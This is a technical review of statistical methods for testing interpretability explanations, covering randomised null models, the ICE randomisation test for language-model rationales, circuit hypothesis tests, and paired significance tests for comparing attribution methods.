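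The test is therefore better suited to checking claims about what a network has learned than to checking whether attributions are faithful. To test faithfulness, an evaluator can keep the trained model and randomise the explanation instead, as the next section describes.

#### Three probing experiments

An appendix applies the test to three kinds of probe, with 100 null models each:

| What the probe predicts | Model | Null models | Compared with a simple baseline | Compared with null models |
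|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of 1,000 IMDb sentences | BERT | All weights random | Every layer much better than guessing | No layer significantly better |
| Part of speech of each word in 500 sentences | BERT | All weights random | Accuracy peaks in the middle layers | Only the middle layers significantly better |
| Latitude and longitude of named places | Pythia-160m | Trained word embeddings, random layers above | Better than guessing even before the first layer | Final layers significantly better |

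The sentiment result does not rule out that BERT's layers contain learned information about sentiment. Their advantage over the random networks grew in the later layers and might have been significant in a study with more sentences. The experiment shows that beating random guessing, the usual standard, is not evidence of learning.

The paper warns against concluding that the early and late layers lack information about parts of speech. Much of this information is present in the individual words and remains after the random layers. The difference between the trained model and the null models shows what training adds, and it is much smaller than the difference from the baseline.

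In the third experiment, the embeddings (the vectors that represent each token before the first layer) gave an R² of about 0.45. Passing them through random layers lowered this to about 0.38 by the final layer, while the trained layers did slightly better. The final trained layers scored about 25 standard deviations above the null models, but the improvement in R² was modest. The figure of 25 is so large because the null models varied little among themselves.

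### Choosing a null model

Each null model removes something different from the trained network, so the choice of null model determines what the comparison tests. The paper lists several null models and recommends that researchers report which they used.

| Null model | What it keeps | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | The architecture and the inputs | Does the result require any training? |
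| One or more blocks of layers random | Everything learned elsewhere, such as the embeddings | Did these layers contribute to the result? |
| Activations rotated at random | All distances and angles between activations | Does the result depend on individual units, or would any set of directions do? |
| Partly trained copy | What the network learned early in training | Did the result appear only later in training? |
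| Shuffled labels | The trained network and its activations | Could the analysis have found this by chance? |

Some of these nulls cannot answer the question a researcher has in mind. Shuffling the labels would not have exposed the probe on the random BERT, because its activations really do contain information about sentiment, and a probe trained on shuffled labels cannot use it. (This shuffling affects only the probe. In the label check by Adebayo and colleagues, the network itself was trained on the shuffled labels.)

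Rotating a network's activations can make a test impossible to pass. A linear probe calculates a weighted sum of the activations, and rotating its weights along with the activations leaves that sum unchanged. An ordinary linear probe therefore does equally well on the rotated activations, however much the network has learned. Rotation is a useful null for testing claims about single units, such as "unit 40 detects negation", because it mixes that unit with all the others.

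Nulls based on rotated activations or shuffled labels require no new training of the network, and the analyst can reuse saved activations. Partly trained copies of the network are available only if the developers kept and released them.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to find meaningful features in a language model without specifying those features in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to reconstruct the model's activations from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers then often use another language model to describe what the texts that activate a feature have in common. They score each description by how well it predicts where the feature is active in other texts. A high score suggests that the feature has a recognisable meaning.

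Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this procedure to Pythia language models of many sizes and to copies whose weights they had randomised in several ways. In many settings, the trained and random models had similar scores for the descriptions and for how well the autoencoder reconstructed the activations.

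One likely reason is the same as for the probe. Text has a lot of structure before any model processes it, and a random transformer preserves some of that structure. A feature that is active only on the word "superb" is easy to describe, but a model can have it without learning anything. The description score rewards it as much as a feature for sarcasm, which a model would have to work out from context.

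The autoencoders may have found different features in the trained and randomised models, even though the average scores were similar. The trained models may have contained more abstract features that did not raise scores on these metrics. Heap and colleagues consider the metrics useful but insufficient, and they recommend routine comparisons with randomised models and new measures of how abstract a feature is.

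### Explanations that fit equally well

Beating every null model shows that an explanation reflects something specific to the trained network, but not that it is the right explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* considers this a deeper problem than false positives and illustrates it with a very small model.

The model has an input X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy X, and the output Y is 1 if either unit is 1. The explanation is a circuit, a part of the network that supposedly produces the behaviour. Shi and colleagues developed hypothesis tests for circuits in 2024. Researchers usually score a circuit by switching off everything outside it and checking whether the output stays the same.

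| Circuit kept | Output when X = 0 | Output when X = 1 | Matches the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| B only | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| A and B | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | No |

The first three circuits have perfect scores, so comparing them with the same null models gives all three the same p-value. Choosing the smallest circuit does not single one out, because A and B are interchangeable. In this situation, the paper recommends reporting all the explanations that fit, rather than only the one the search found.

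Further interventions can sometimes distinguish between these circuits. If an experimenter forces A to be 1 while X is 0, the model outputs 1. This rules out the circuit with only B, which predicts 0 because it leaves out A. Forcing B to be 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way, leaving the circuit with both units. This was easy because the experimenter knew where the two pathways were. In a large network, a redundant pathway may operate only on certain inputs, and researchers do not know in advance which interventions would reveal it.

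## Testing an explanation against random explanations

An evaluator can also randomise the explanation instead of the model. The evaluator draws many random explanations of the same size, scores them on the same trained network, and counts how many score at least as well as the real one. Fifty random explanations, unlike a single one, show the range of scores that guessing produces, which is enough to calculate a p-value.

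### The ICE procedure

Intervention-Consistent Explanation (ICE), a framework released as a preprint in March 2026, applies this test to rationales for language models. For each input, the evaluator:

1. scores the tokens with an attribution method and takes the top share as the rationale (20 per cent in the main comparison of operators);
2. keeps the rationale and takes out everything else with a removal operator;
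3. calculates the normalised score retention, which is the share of the model's original score that remains;
4. draws 50 random sets with the same number of tokens and treats them in the same way;
5. compares the rationale's retention with the 50 random values.

The evaluator then repeats these steps with a second operator. The two operators are deletion, which drops the other tokens, and retrieval infill, which replaces them with tokens from the same collection of texts, excluding blacklisted words that would give away the label. Retrieval infill is meant to keep the input closer to natural text.

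In ICE's film-review example, the rationale has a retention of 0.79 under deletion and 0.39 under infill. If the model had given the full review a score of 0.90, about 0.71 would remain in one case and 0.35 in the other. It is tempting to conclude that the rationale is good under deletion and poor under infill, but random sets may also retain less under infill. The effect size allows for this:

Effect size = (retention of the rationale − mean retention of the random sets) / standard deviation of the random sets

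Suppose the random sets average 0.55 under deletion, with a standard deviation of 0.16, and 0.30 under infill, with a standard deviation of 0.06. (These four numbers are invented.) The effect size is then 1.5 under both operators, so the rationale outperforms the random sets by the same number of standard deviations in each case.

The win rate is the share of random sets that the rationale outscores. The p-value is calculated as for randomised networks, with random sets in place of null models. A rationale that outscores 46 of 50 random sets has a win rate of 92 per cent, but its p-value is (1 + 4)/(50 + 1), or about 0.098, because the other four sets score at least as high. To get below 0.05, it has to outscore at least 49 of the 50. The added 1 counts the rationale itself among the 51 candidates, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 0.02.

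Drawing more sets lowers this limit only while there are new sets to draw. The eight-word film review from the start of the report has 28 different pairs of words. Even if the rationale is the best pair, about one draw in 28 will pick the same pair and tie with it, so p settles at about 0.036 however many draws the evaluator makes. A one-word rationale for that review could never be significant, because its p-value would settle no lower than 1/8.

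### Correcting over many inputs

An evaluator who tests 500 inputs gets 500 p-values, and about 25 of them would fall below 0.05 even if every rationale were random. ICE corrects for this with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant, here to 10 per cent. This is less strict than the Bonferroni correction, which limits the chance of even one false positive.

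The evaluator sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th with k × 0.10/m. The largest k that passes sets the cut-off, and all the p-values up to that one count as significant. Suppose five inputs, with 50 random sets each, give these values:

| k | p-value | Threshold | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/51 = 0.0196 | 0.02 | Yes |
| 2 | 2/51 = 0.0392 | 0.04 | Yes |
| 3 | 3/51 = 0.0588 | 0.06 | Yes |
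| 4 | 11/51 = 0.216 | 0.08 | No |
| 5 | 31/51 = 0.608 | 0.10 | No |

Three inputs are significant. Bonferroni at the same level would use a threshold of 0.02 throughout and accept only one.

The procedure works poorly with a small number of random sets. With 100 random sets, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or 0.0099. With 500 inputs corrected together at 0.10, the k-th threshold is 0.0002 × k, which does not reach 0.0099 until k is 50. If 49 rationales beat all of their random sets and the rest do poorly, nothing is significant. A significant result requires either 50 rationales that beat all of their random sets or a larger number that come close, such as 100 that each lose to at most one. The share of significant inputs is therefore either zero or at least 10 per cent.

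ICE's results for BERT, an encoder model, have this pattern. They cover four attribution methods on five datasets, most with 500 inputs. Of the 20 significance rates, 17 are 0 per cent and the other three are 11.4, 33.2 and 57.4 per cent.

A method can get a rate of 0 per cent even if some of its rationales beat chance. Guessing would put only about five of 500 rationales ahead of all their random sets. A method could beat all the random sets on 49 inputs, about ten times as many, and still get a rate of zero. The zeros may well be correct, but with 100 random sets the test could have given a rate above zero only if the effect was widespread.

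If only one input out of 500 stands out, the evaluator would need 4,999 random sets for it to be significant. With the 50 sets that ICE uses for language models, at least 99 inputs have to reach significance together.

### Results for language models

The main experiment covers seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, including GPT-2, two versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral. Each model performs four English tasks: classifying short film reviews (SST-2), classifying long ones (IMDB), identifying news topics (AG News), and judging whether one sentence follows from another (e-SNLI). The experiment uses 500 examples per task and two attribution methods, attention and the gradient. Combining the models, tasks and methods gives 56 configurations for each operator.

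#### Changing the operator

ICE's developers treat a win rate above 55 per cent as positive evidence of faithfulness. For attention, switching from deletion to infill moved 5 of the 28 combinations of model and task across that line:

| Model and task | Win rate, deletion | Win rate, infill | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B, e-SNLI | 86.4% | 42.6% | −43.8 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, IMDB | 52.5% | 75.3% | +22.8 |
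| DeepSeek 7B, SST-2 | 62.2% | 53.9% | −8.3 |
| GPT-2, SST-2 | 60.6% | 52.4% | −8.2 |
| LFM2-2.6B, AG News | 57.0% | 51.1% | −5.9 |

The developers conclude that an explanation's faithfulness depends on the operator. The top row strongly supports this. Llama's attention on e-SNLI is among the best results in the study under deletion but worse than guessing under infill.

The other rows are weaker evidence. The developers report 95% confidence intervals of up to 5.5 points either side of a win rate, and these would be slightly wider near 50 per cent, so the last three changes could partly be noise. The median change over all 28 comparisons was about 3 points. Counting crossings also misses some large changes, such as Llama 3.2's rise from 71.3 to 91.8 per cent on IMDB, where both values are above the line. The choice of operator made little difference in most configurations and a very large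 difference in a few, which can't be identified in advance from the deletion scores.

Infill is also imperfect because its replacement words can contain clues to the label, and the blacklist had no topic words for AG News. An audit of 490 examples found such clues in 3.7 per cent of them, but the clues had no significant effect on the win rate.

#### Worse than random

Under deletion, 18 of the 56 configurations had win rates below 50 per cent, which the developers call "anti-faithful". In one case, a review contained the words "gorgeous, witty, seductive", but the gradient in Llama 3.1 selected the word "a" rather than any of the adjectives, and every random set did better. A raw retention score would not have shown that the rationale was worse than a random one.

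The total of 18 is less convincing, because the label applies to anything below 50 per cent, while rates from 50 to 55 per cent count as near-random. A method whose true win rate was exactly 50 per cent would be called anti-faithful about half the time. These are ten of the 18:

| Model and task | Attribution | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B, AG News | Attention | 49.4% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, AG News | Attention | 47.5% |
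| Llama 3.1-8B, SST-2 | Gradient | 46.0% |
| LFM2-2.6B, SST-2 | Attention | 45.4% |
| GPT-2, IMDB | Attention | 44.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, SST-2 | Gradient | 42.4% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, AG News | Gradient | 42.2% |
| DeepSeek 7B, SST-2 | Gradient | 40.5% |
| DeepSeek 7B, AG News | Gradient | 39.1% |
| GPT-2, e-SNLI | Gradient | 29.5% |

With a margin of error of 5.5 points, the top four cannot be distinguished from chance, and GPT-2 on IMDB is borderline. So at least four of the 18 do not support the claim that the explanations are worse than random. Five others in the table are far enough below 50 per cent to support it, although the intervals are not adjusted for examining 56 configurations.

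Ties can also push a win rate below 50 per cent. In a small test on GPT-2, replacing tokens with a mask symbol instead of deleting them cut attention's win rate from 59.8 to 13 per cent. The developers explain that masking makes the model's outputs degenerate. If many sets then receive the same score and ties do not count as wins, even a random rationale would win much less than half the time.

#### Other settings that move the win rate

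The prompt matters as much as the operator. On SST-2, attention's win rate ranged from 43.4 to 72.7 per cent across five wordings of the instruction to GPT-2. GPT-2 could also barely do the task. Its accuracy with one of these prompts was 52 per cent, and guessing would give about 50. An explanation can be faithful to a model that guesses, but the results may not generalise well to models that can do the task.

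Changing the length of the rationale can reverse which of two methods scores higher. For GPT-2 on German text, the gradient scored higher than attention when the rationale held 10 per cent of the tokens (54.5 against 47.2 per cent), but attention scored much higher when it held 50 per cent (66.6 against 42.0 per cent).

This experiment also casts doubt on one of ICE's most striking results. In the main multilingual comparison, GPT-2's attention had a win rate of 15.8 per cent on French, among the lowest in the study. In the experiment on rationale length, the same model and attribution method had French win rates between 47.6 and 49.0 per cent at all five lengths. The sample or the prompt may have differed between the experiments, but the gap of more than 30 points should be explained before anyone relies on either number.

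### ERASER's scores and reasoning steps

ICE's verdicts on token rationales were also compared with verdicts based on ERASER-style scores, which have no random comparison. On comprehensiveness, the two disagreed in 44 per cent of 120 configurations, or about 53. In 92 per cent of these disagreements, the verdict was positive under the ERASER-style score but not under ICE. The raw scores in the disputed cases were high, typically 0.65 to 0.99, but removing random tokens produced similar scores, so the damage came from removing text at all rather than from which tokens were removed.

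This is a good argument for random comparisons, but the figure of 44 per cent depends on two cut-offs. DeYoung and colleagues define comprehensiveness as a continuous score with no pass mark, so anyone who wants a verdict has to add one. Suppose a rationale scores 0.70 and has a win rate of 52 per cent. With pass marks of 0.5 for the raw score and 55 per cent for the win rate, it passes the first test and fails the second. The same rationale would fail both if the first mark were raised to 0.75, or pass both if the second were instead lowered to 50 per cent. A rank correlation between the two scores would avoid this problem. DeYoung and colleagues also printed results for random word scores beside the real ones, so readers could already use their tables to make a rough version of ICE's comparison.

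An evaluator can also apply ICE's test to the reasoning steps a language model writes before its answer. The evaluator removes some of the steps, asks the model to answer again, and compares the effect with that of removing randomly chosen steps. This requires no access to the model's internals.

Whether the evaluator removes tokens or whole steps can change an evaluation's conclusion. On 50 arithmetic problems, DeepSeek-R1-7B's reasoning scored 0.13 for necessity with tokens removed and 0.80 with whole steps removed. Removing scattered tokens may leave enough of each sentence for the model to recover the argument.

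The developers also combine necessity and sufficiency into one score, necessity × (1 − sufficiency), and call reasoning "decorative" when it scores below 0.15. One commercial model answered 95 per cent of the arithmetic problems correctly, and its reasoning scored 0.01, which suggests it did not need the steps. But the score is also low when a few steps are enough to reach the answer, for example when the last step states the result. The developers describe these findings as preliminary.

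### Earlier tests of the same kind

In 2022, before ICE, Gevaert and colleagues tested 14 attribution methods on eight image datasets, comparing each method's scores on 256 images with those of a map of random values. Deletion removes the same number of pixels whichever map sets the order, so the random explanations automatically matched the method's in size. They also considered three ways of replacing the removed pixels. ICE's developers therefore claim too much when they present it as the first framework to use randomisation tests with random explanations of matched size. Gevaert and colleagues' test checks whether a method beats random scores across a set of images, whereas ICE also gives a p-value for each input.

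Random explanations have also been used to evaluate faithfulness metrics. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) judges a metric by how often it gives the better score to the more faithful of two explanations. According to *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023), random explanations serve as the unfaithful ones in this measure. Dembinsky and colleagues list 15 studies under significance checks, though not all of them ran a formal test.

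The closest precedent is work on circuits, where researchers had already drawn random alternatives of equal size and calculated p-values in 2024. ICE's contribution is to combine many random sets per input with more than one removal operator when testing rationales in language models. The operator results show why this combination is useful.

### The same test for circuits

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) treats a language model as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and the layers between them, and the edges carry the output of one node to another. A circuit is a subset of the edges.

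Running a circuit alone raises the same problem as removing words, because each node still needs values for the inputs that the missing edges carried. One operator sets these inputs to zero, and another takes them from a run on a slightly altered text. For the sentence "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19", the altered version replaces 1973 with 1901. The model should complete the original with a number above 73. The change removes this constraint and leaves the rest of the sentence intact.

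#### Three strict tests

Shi and colleagues first ask whether a circuit has three ideal properties:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model do better than each other about equally often. The null hypothesis is that the circuit's share of wins is between 40 and 60 per cent.
- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the remaining network's performance has no statistical relationship with the full model's. A permutation test shuffles one set of scores to see how much relationship chance would produce.
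- Minimality: every edge matters. The test adds a random path to the circuit, removes an edge from that path and records the change in performance. An original edge that makes no more difference than most of these added edges is unnecessary.

They applied the tests to six circuits. Two are synthetic, in networks compiled from a known program, so the correct circuit is certain. Researchers had found the other four by hand in trained models.

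| Circuit | Task | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two synthetic circuits | Reverse a sequence; count a symbol's share | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Continue a pattern seen earlier in the text | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Name the next variable in a code comment | Fail | Fail | Unclear |
| Indirect object | Complete "John gave an apple to" with "Mary" | Fail | Fail | Fail |
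| Greater-than | Complete a range of years | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The docstring entry is unclear because the paper's main text calls this circuit minimal, but an appendix reports that fewer than half of its edges differ significantly from irrelevant ones.

The circuits found by hand failed the equivalence test by a wide margin. They did better than the full model on between 3 and 24 per cent of inputs, whereas equal performance would give about 50 per cent. Other results suggest that some circuits were too large, because about half the edges of the greater-than circuit and a fifth of those in the indirect-object circuit could be removed without much change in faithfulness.

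Passing these tests is weaker evidence than failing them. The null hypothesis is that the circuit is good, so a circuit passes when the data don't provide enough evidence of a fault, which is more likely with a small dataset. The induction circuit passed the independence test with a p-value of 0.669, but its dataset has only 40 text sequences. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often their equivalence and independence tests miss a real fault.

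#### Comparison with random circuits

Two more flexible tests resemble ICE. One, the sufficiency test, checks whether the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour better than random circuits do. Shi and colleagues build 100 random circuits, each by combining random paths from the input to the output until the circuit has the required number of edges.

ICE's null hypothesis is that the rationale is no better than a random draw. Shi and colleagues use a more demanding one, that the circuit beats fewer than 90 per cent of random circuits, and apply a binomial test to see whether it wins too often for that to be plausible. With 100 random circuits, the circuit has to beat at least 96 to pass, and it would need the same number to get a p-value below 0.05 from ICE's formula. With 1,000 random circuits, the binomial test requires a win rate of only about 92 per cent, while ICE's formula still requires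 about 95.

Choosing 90 per cent has the advantage of setting a standard for how good the circuit must be. Comparing the circuit with more random circuits makes the estimate of its win rate more precise without changing that standard.

All four circuits passed comfortably. The induction and docstring circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 30 per cent of the full model's edges. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits with as much as 90 per cent of the edges. So circuits that fail every strict test can still be far better than chance, and comparing them only with random circuits would not have revealed their faults.

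Shi and colleagues also suggest a stricter comparison. If a circuit contains everything that matters, a random circuit should match it only when the random circuit includes all of it. The induction circuit came closer to this ideal than the docstring circuit, although the two had similar results in the ordinary comparison.

The other flexible test, partial necessity, removes the circuit and asks whether this does more damage than removing a random one of the same size. The answer depends on where the random circuits come from:

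| Source of the random circuits | Induction | Indirect object | Greater-than | Docstring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edges outside the circuit | More damage | More damage | More damage | More damage |
| Edges anywhere in the model | More damage | More damage | More damage | Not more |

Random circuits from anywhere in the model can include some of the important edges, so they are harder to beat.

The choice of removal operator affected these results too. Removing the indirect-object or greater-than circuit did more damage than removing the entire model when the replacement inputs came from altered texts, but not when they were zeros. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to establish its quality.

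*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which proposed testing explanations against randomised networks, calls these tests the closest existing version of the practice it recommends. However, they use random circuits in a trained network to test whether the choice of edges matters, whereas randomising the network tests whether its training matters.

### Choosing the random explanations

ICE matches random sets to the rationale only by size, so the rationale can beat them because of other differences. Most words in a sentence are not adjectives, so a random set contains many words like "the" and "is". On film reviews, a program that picked adjectives without using the model would beat such sets nearly every time. Its low p-values would be correct, since its choices are better than random ones, but they would not show that it had explained the model.

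The random sets of words should share with the explanation any property that is not being tested. For example, an evaluator can test whether a method does more than pick adjectives by drawing random sets with the same parts of speech as the rationale. If the method selects phrases, the random sets should also consist of neighbouring words. A closer match makes the test harder to pass and its result more specific, but it also leaves fewer different sets to draw, which raises the smallest possible p-value.

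A null distribution can also come from shuffling a model's outputs. *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025) changes one property of an image in small steps, such as the colour of a cat's fur, and measures how strongly the classifier's output responds. It then shuffles the outputs among the steps, which breaks any link between colour and output, and recalculates the response. If few shuffles produce a response as strong as the real one, the property has a systematic effect. This tests whether a chosen property matters, but does not compare it with other properties the explanation could have named.

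#### Searching over many features

When researchers search thousands of features and report the best one, comparing it with a typical random feature is too easy a test, because the best of thousands will look good by luck. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) instead compares it with the best feature found in each of 200 searches with shuffled labels. In each search, the best feature is the sparse-autoencoder feature whose average activation differs most between the two labelled groups. That difference was 31.55 with the real labels and averaged 1.43 across the shuffles. No shuffle came close to 31.55, so p is 1/201, or just under 0.005.

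Each shuffle repeats the whole search, so the comparison needs no further correction for the number of features. The result still depends on the choice of statistic. Dividing each difference by the feature's standard deviation normally makes features easier to compare, but here it made the random labels look better than the real ones, because under random labels that standard deviation reflected mainly the autoencoder's reconstruction errors. The test also shows only that some feature separates the two groups, not that the feature controls what the model does.

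#### Cost

ICE multiplies the computation by about 50, because the model must process every random set. Its developers report about 15 minutes per model and dataset on one consumer graphics card, and about 200 hours for the whole study. They have not yet tested ways to reduce the computation for models above 70 billion parameters. Testing circuits in small models takes much less computation, and Shi and colleagues' software evaluates hundreds of them in a few minutes on a single processor.

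Shuffling takes far less computation because it reuses outputs the model has already produced. *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* uses 10,000 shuffles, so its smallest possible p-value is about 0.0001, and it sets the significance level at 0.01. For ICE, 10,000 random sets on each of 500 inputs would take five million runs of the model.

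Evaluators can save some of this computation by scoring the random sets once and reusing the scores for every attribution method that selects the same number of tokens. They can also stop early on inputs where the rationale can no longer reach significance. For example, once three of the first ten random sets have matched a rationale, its p-value with 50 sets can't fall below 4/51, or 0.078.

Matching the number of random sets to the purpose of the test saves the most computation. A doctor or loan officer who relies on one explanation needs a p-value for that explanation, which takes hundreds or thousands of random sets. A researcher who wants to know whether a method beats guessing on average needs far fewer per input. Each input then contributes one number, such as its win rate minus 50 per cent, and a single test over 500 such numbers requires no correction for testing many inputs. For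 this test, adding inputs is usually a better use of computing time than drawing more random sets for each one.

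## Testing whether one explanation method beats another

A method that beats random explanations may still be no better than its rivals. Papers usually support the claim that it is with a table of results in which the best mean is in bold. These results come from *Playing the Network Backward* (2026), which derives new attribution methods by treating the backward pass through a network as a two-player game:

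| Method | Share of the top-scoring pixels that lie on the object |
|---|---|
| Routing Game with averaging (new) | **0.836** |
| KernelSHAP | 0.823 |
| LRP-γ, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.816 |
| AttnLRP, a version for transformers | 0.809 |

The bold number shows only which method had the highest mean on these 565 images. Another 565 images might have produced a different order, and the means alone don't show how likely that is. According to the paper's tests, the new method's lead over KernelSHAP was not significant, but its lead over LRP-γ was.

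### Five sources of variation

The choice of images is only one reason why a second experiment might have a different result. Each source of variation needs its own kind of repetition:

| Source | What the evaluator repeats | Claim that the repetition supports |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The comparison on more images or texts | A beats B on average for this trained model |
| The explainer's own sampling | LIME or SHAP with new random perturbations | The result does not depend on one lucky run |
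| Training | The training, from a new random seed | A beats B for models trained in this way |
| Architecture | The comparison on other kinds of network | A beats B for more than one kind of network |
| Dataset | The comparison on other tasks | A beats B for more than one task |

Many studies use thousands of images and one trained network. Suppose an evaluator trains M networks from different seeds and compares two methods on N new images for each. The uncertainty of the average difference between the methods then has two parts:

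Variance of the average = (variance between networks) / M + (variance between images) / (M × N)

The first part does not contain N, so more images cannot reduce it. Suppose the true difference between the methods has a standard deviation of 0.03 from one trained network to the next, and the difference on single images has a standard deviation of 0.20. With one network and 10,000 images, the standard error is 0.002 for a claim about that network but 0.030 for a claim about networks trained in the same way. Using ten networks with 1,000 images each requires the same number of explanations and reduces the standard error for the broader claim to 0.010.

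*How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (Kechyn, 2026) covers two of the five sources. Kechyn trained one network on 174,685 series of grocery sales, drew 30 series at random, and measured how much faster the forecast changed when he masked inputs in order of attribution than in random order. The gap averaged 0.217, with p = 0.00003. He repeated the evaluation with five random draws of SHAP's reference data, and the average gap stayed between 0.216 and 0.263.

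The result therefore holds on average for other series and other runs of SHAP, but not for every series, and a retrained network might behave differently. The gaps had a standard deviation of 0.24, so if they followed a normal distribution, the attributions would do worse than random order on about 18 per cent of series. Kechyn warns readers not to assume that the method explains each series equally well.

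### Tests for two methods on the same inputs

When two methods explain the same inputs, the evaluator should subtract one score from the other on each input and test the differences. Every method scores high on some inputs, and the subtraction removes this shared variation. If each method's scores have a standard deviation of 0.25 and the two sets have a correlation of 0.8, the differences have a standard deviation of 0.16. An evaluator who gave each method separate inputs would need five times as many inputs per method for the same precision.

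Pairing also explains why two methods can differ significantly even when their confidence intervals overlap. In the table above, the interval for LRP-γ runs from 0.800 to 0.832 and that for the new method from 0.815 to 0.857. Each interval includes the variation between easy and difficult images, but most of that variation cancels when one method's score is subtracted from the other's on each image.

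#### The t-test and the Wilcoxon test

The paired t-test divides the mean difference between paired scores by its standard error. *CASE* (2025) uses it to compare a new attribution method with each of its rivals. The evaluation removes the 5 per cent of each image that a method ranks highest and records the drop in the model's confidence. The null hypothesis is that the new method's mean drop is no larger than the rival's. This one-sided test can't show that the rival is significantly better, so it helps to look at the means too.

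With few inputs, one extreme value can make a t-test miss a consistent advantage. Suppose method A scores higher than method B on all eight film reviews in a set, by 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.06, 0.07 and 0.60. The mean difference is 0.11, but the last review raises the standard deviation of the differences to 0.20, and the t-test gives p = 0.16.

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test uses the order of the differences instead of their size. *Rethinking Log Odds* (2022) calls it a non-parametric version of the paired t-test, so it does not require a normal distribution. The evaluator ranks the differences from smallest to largest, ignoring their signs, and adds up the ranks separately for A's wins and B's wins. Here the sums are 36 and 0. If neither method were better, each difference would be equally likely to favour A or B, which makes 256 equally likely patterns of signs. Only two are this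 one-sided, so p is 2/256, or 0.008.

The Wilcoxon test assumes that the differences are spread symmetrically around their centre. The sign test counts only wins, so it doesn't need this assumption. It gives the same p-value here but usually detects fewer real differences. The two tests can give different results without either being wrong, as can means and wins when summarising scores.

#### Bootstrap and McNemar

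The paired bootstrap works for almost any summary, including medians. The evaluator draws inputs from the original sample with replacement, keeping both methods' scores on each input together, until the new sample is as large as the original. Some inputs appear more than once and others not at all. The evaluator then recalculates the difference between the methods. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95 per cent of these differences form a confidence interval. If one image contributes several scores, the evaluator should draw whole images, because scores from the same image are not independent. The bootstrap is unreliable for very small samples, which may not represent the range of possible inputs.

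Some metrics record only success or failure. The pointing game, for example, counts a hit if the highest-scoring pixel lies on the object. McNemar's test ignores inputs on which both methods succeed or both fail and tests whether the rest are split evenly. Suppose A hits on 80 of 100 images and B on 70:

| Images where only A hits | Images where only B hits | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.002 |
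| 30 | 20 | 0.20 |

The hit rates are the same in both rows, so the rates alone do not determine the p-value. *Beyond Answer Voting* (2026) gives a real calculation, though the paper is about correcting language models' reasoning rather than explaining it. The two procedures it compares disagreed on 92 questions, split 63 to 29, which gives p = 0.0005. The paper notes that all the answers came from one random seed, so this p-value does not measure whether the result would hold with another seed.

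### Holm's correction

A new method usually has several rivals, and each comparison is another chance of a false positive. Holm's correction limits the chance of even one false positive, as Bonferroni's does, but detects more real differences. The evaluator sorts the m p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, and stops at the first one that fails. In this invented example, a new method has four rivals:

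| Rival | p-value | Threshold | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.004 | 0.05/4 = 0.0125 | Yes |
| LIME | 0.015 | 0.05/3 = 0.0167 | Yes |
| Grad-CAM | 0.030 | 0.05/2 = 0.025 | No |
| SHAP | 0.040 | 0.05/1 = 0.05 | No |

The p-value for SHAP is below its threshold, but Holm's procedure has already stopped at Grad-CAM, so the SHAP result does not count as significant. Bonferroni would use a threshold of 0.0125 for every comparison, and only the first result would be significant. Holm never gives fewer significant results than Bonferroni and needs no extra assumptions, so there is little reason to use Bonferroni. Both are stricter than the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure from the previous section.

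### A tested comparison of attribution methods

*Playing the Network Backward* combines most of these steps. It tries 2,021 configurations of the old and new methods on 50 validation images and picks settings for each method. It then scores the chosen settings once on the 565 test images. If the settings were picked on the test images, a method with many adjustable settings could win because one of them happened to suit those images.

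The differences are tested with a paired bootstrap, or with McNemar's test for the pointing game. Holm's correction is then applied within each metric. The table gives some of the results. Pixel flipping is a removal metric on which lower scores are better, and maximum sensitivity is a robustness metric. All rows except the last are for ViT-B/16, a vision transformer.

| Metric | Best method | Compared with | Significant |
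|---|---|---|---|
| Share of attribution on the object | Routing Game, 0.711 | LRP-γ, 0.644 | Yes |
| Share of top pixels on the object | Routing Game with averaging, 0.836 | KernelSHAP, 0.823 | No |
| Pointing game | KernelSHAP, 0.961 | Routing Game with averaging, 0.855 | Yes |
| Pixel flipping, first 20% | AttnLRP, 6.43 | Routing Game, 7.48 | Yes |
| Maximum sensitivity (lower is better) | Routing Game at default settings, 0.166 | The same with averaging, 0.170 | No |
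| Share of attribution on the object, ResNet-50 | Routing Game, 0.719 | LRP-γ, 0.711 | Yes |

The new methods are clearly better at placing attribution on the object, while relevance propagation is better at pixel flipping. Choosing the Routing Game's settings for faithfulness instead of localisation improved its pixel-flipping score to 6.78, still behind AttnLRP. The paper acknowledges that matching an object's outline is not the same as faithfulness, so its tests support only a claim about localisation.

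KernelSHAP's win in the pointing game is statistically significant but partly an artefact of the scoring. KernelSHAP gives every pixel in a large region the same score, and the metric counts a hit if any of the tied pixels lies on the object. When the evaluators picked one of the tied pixels at random, KernelSHAP fell below the Routing Game with averaging.

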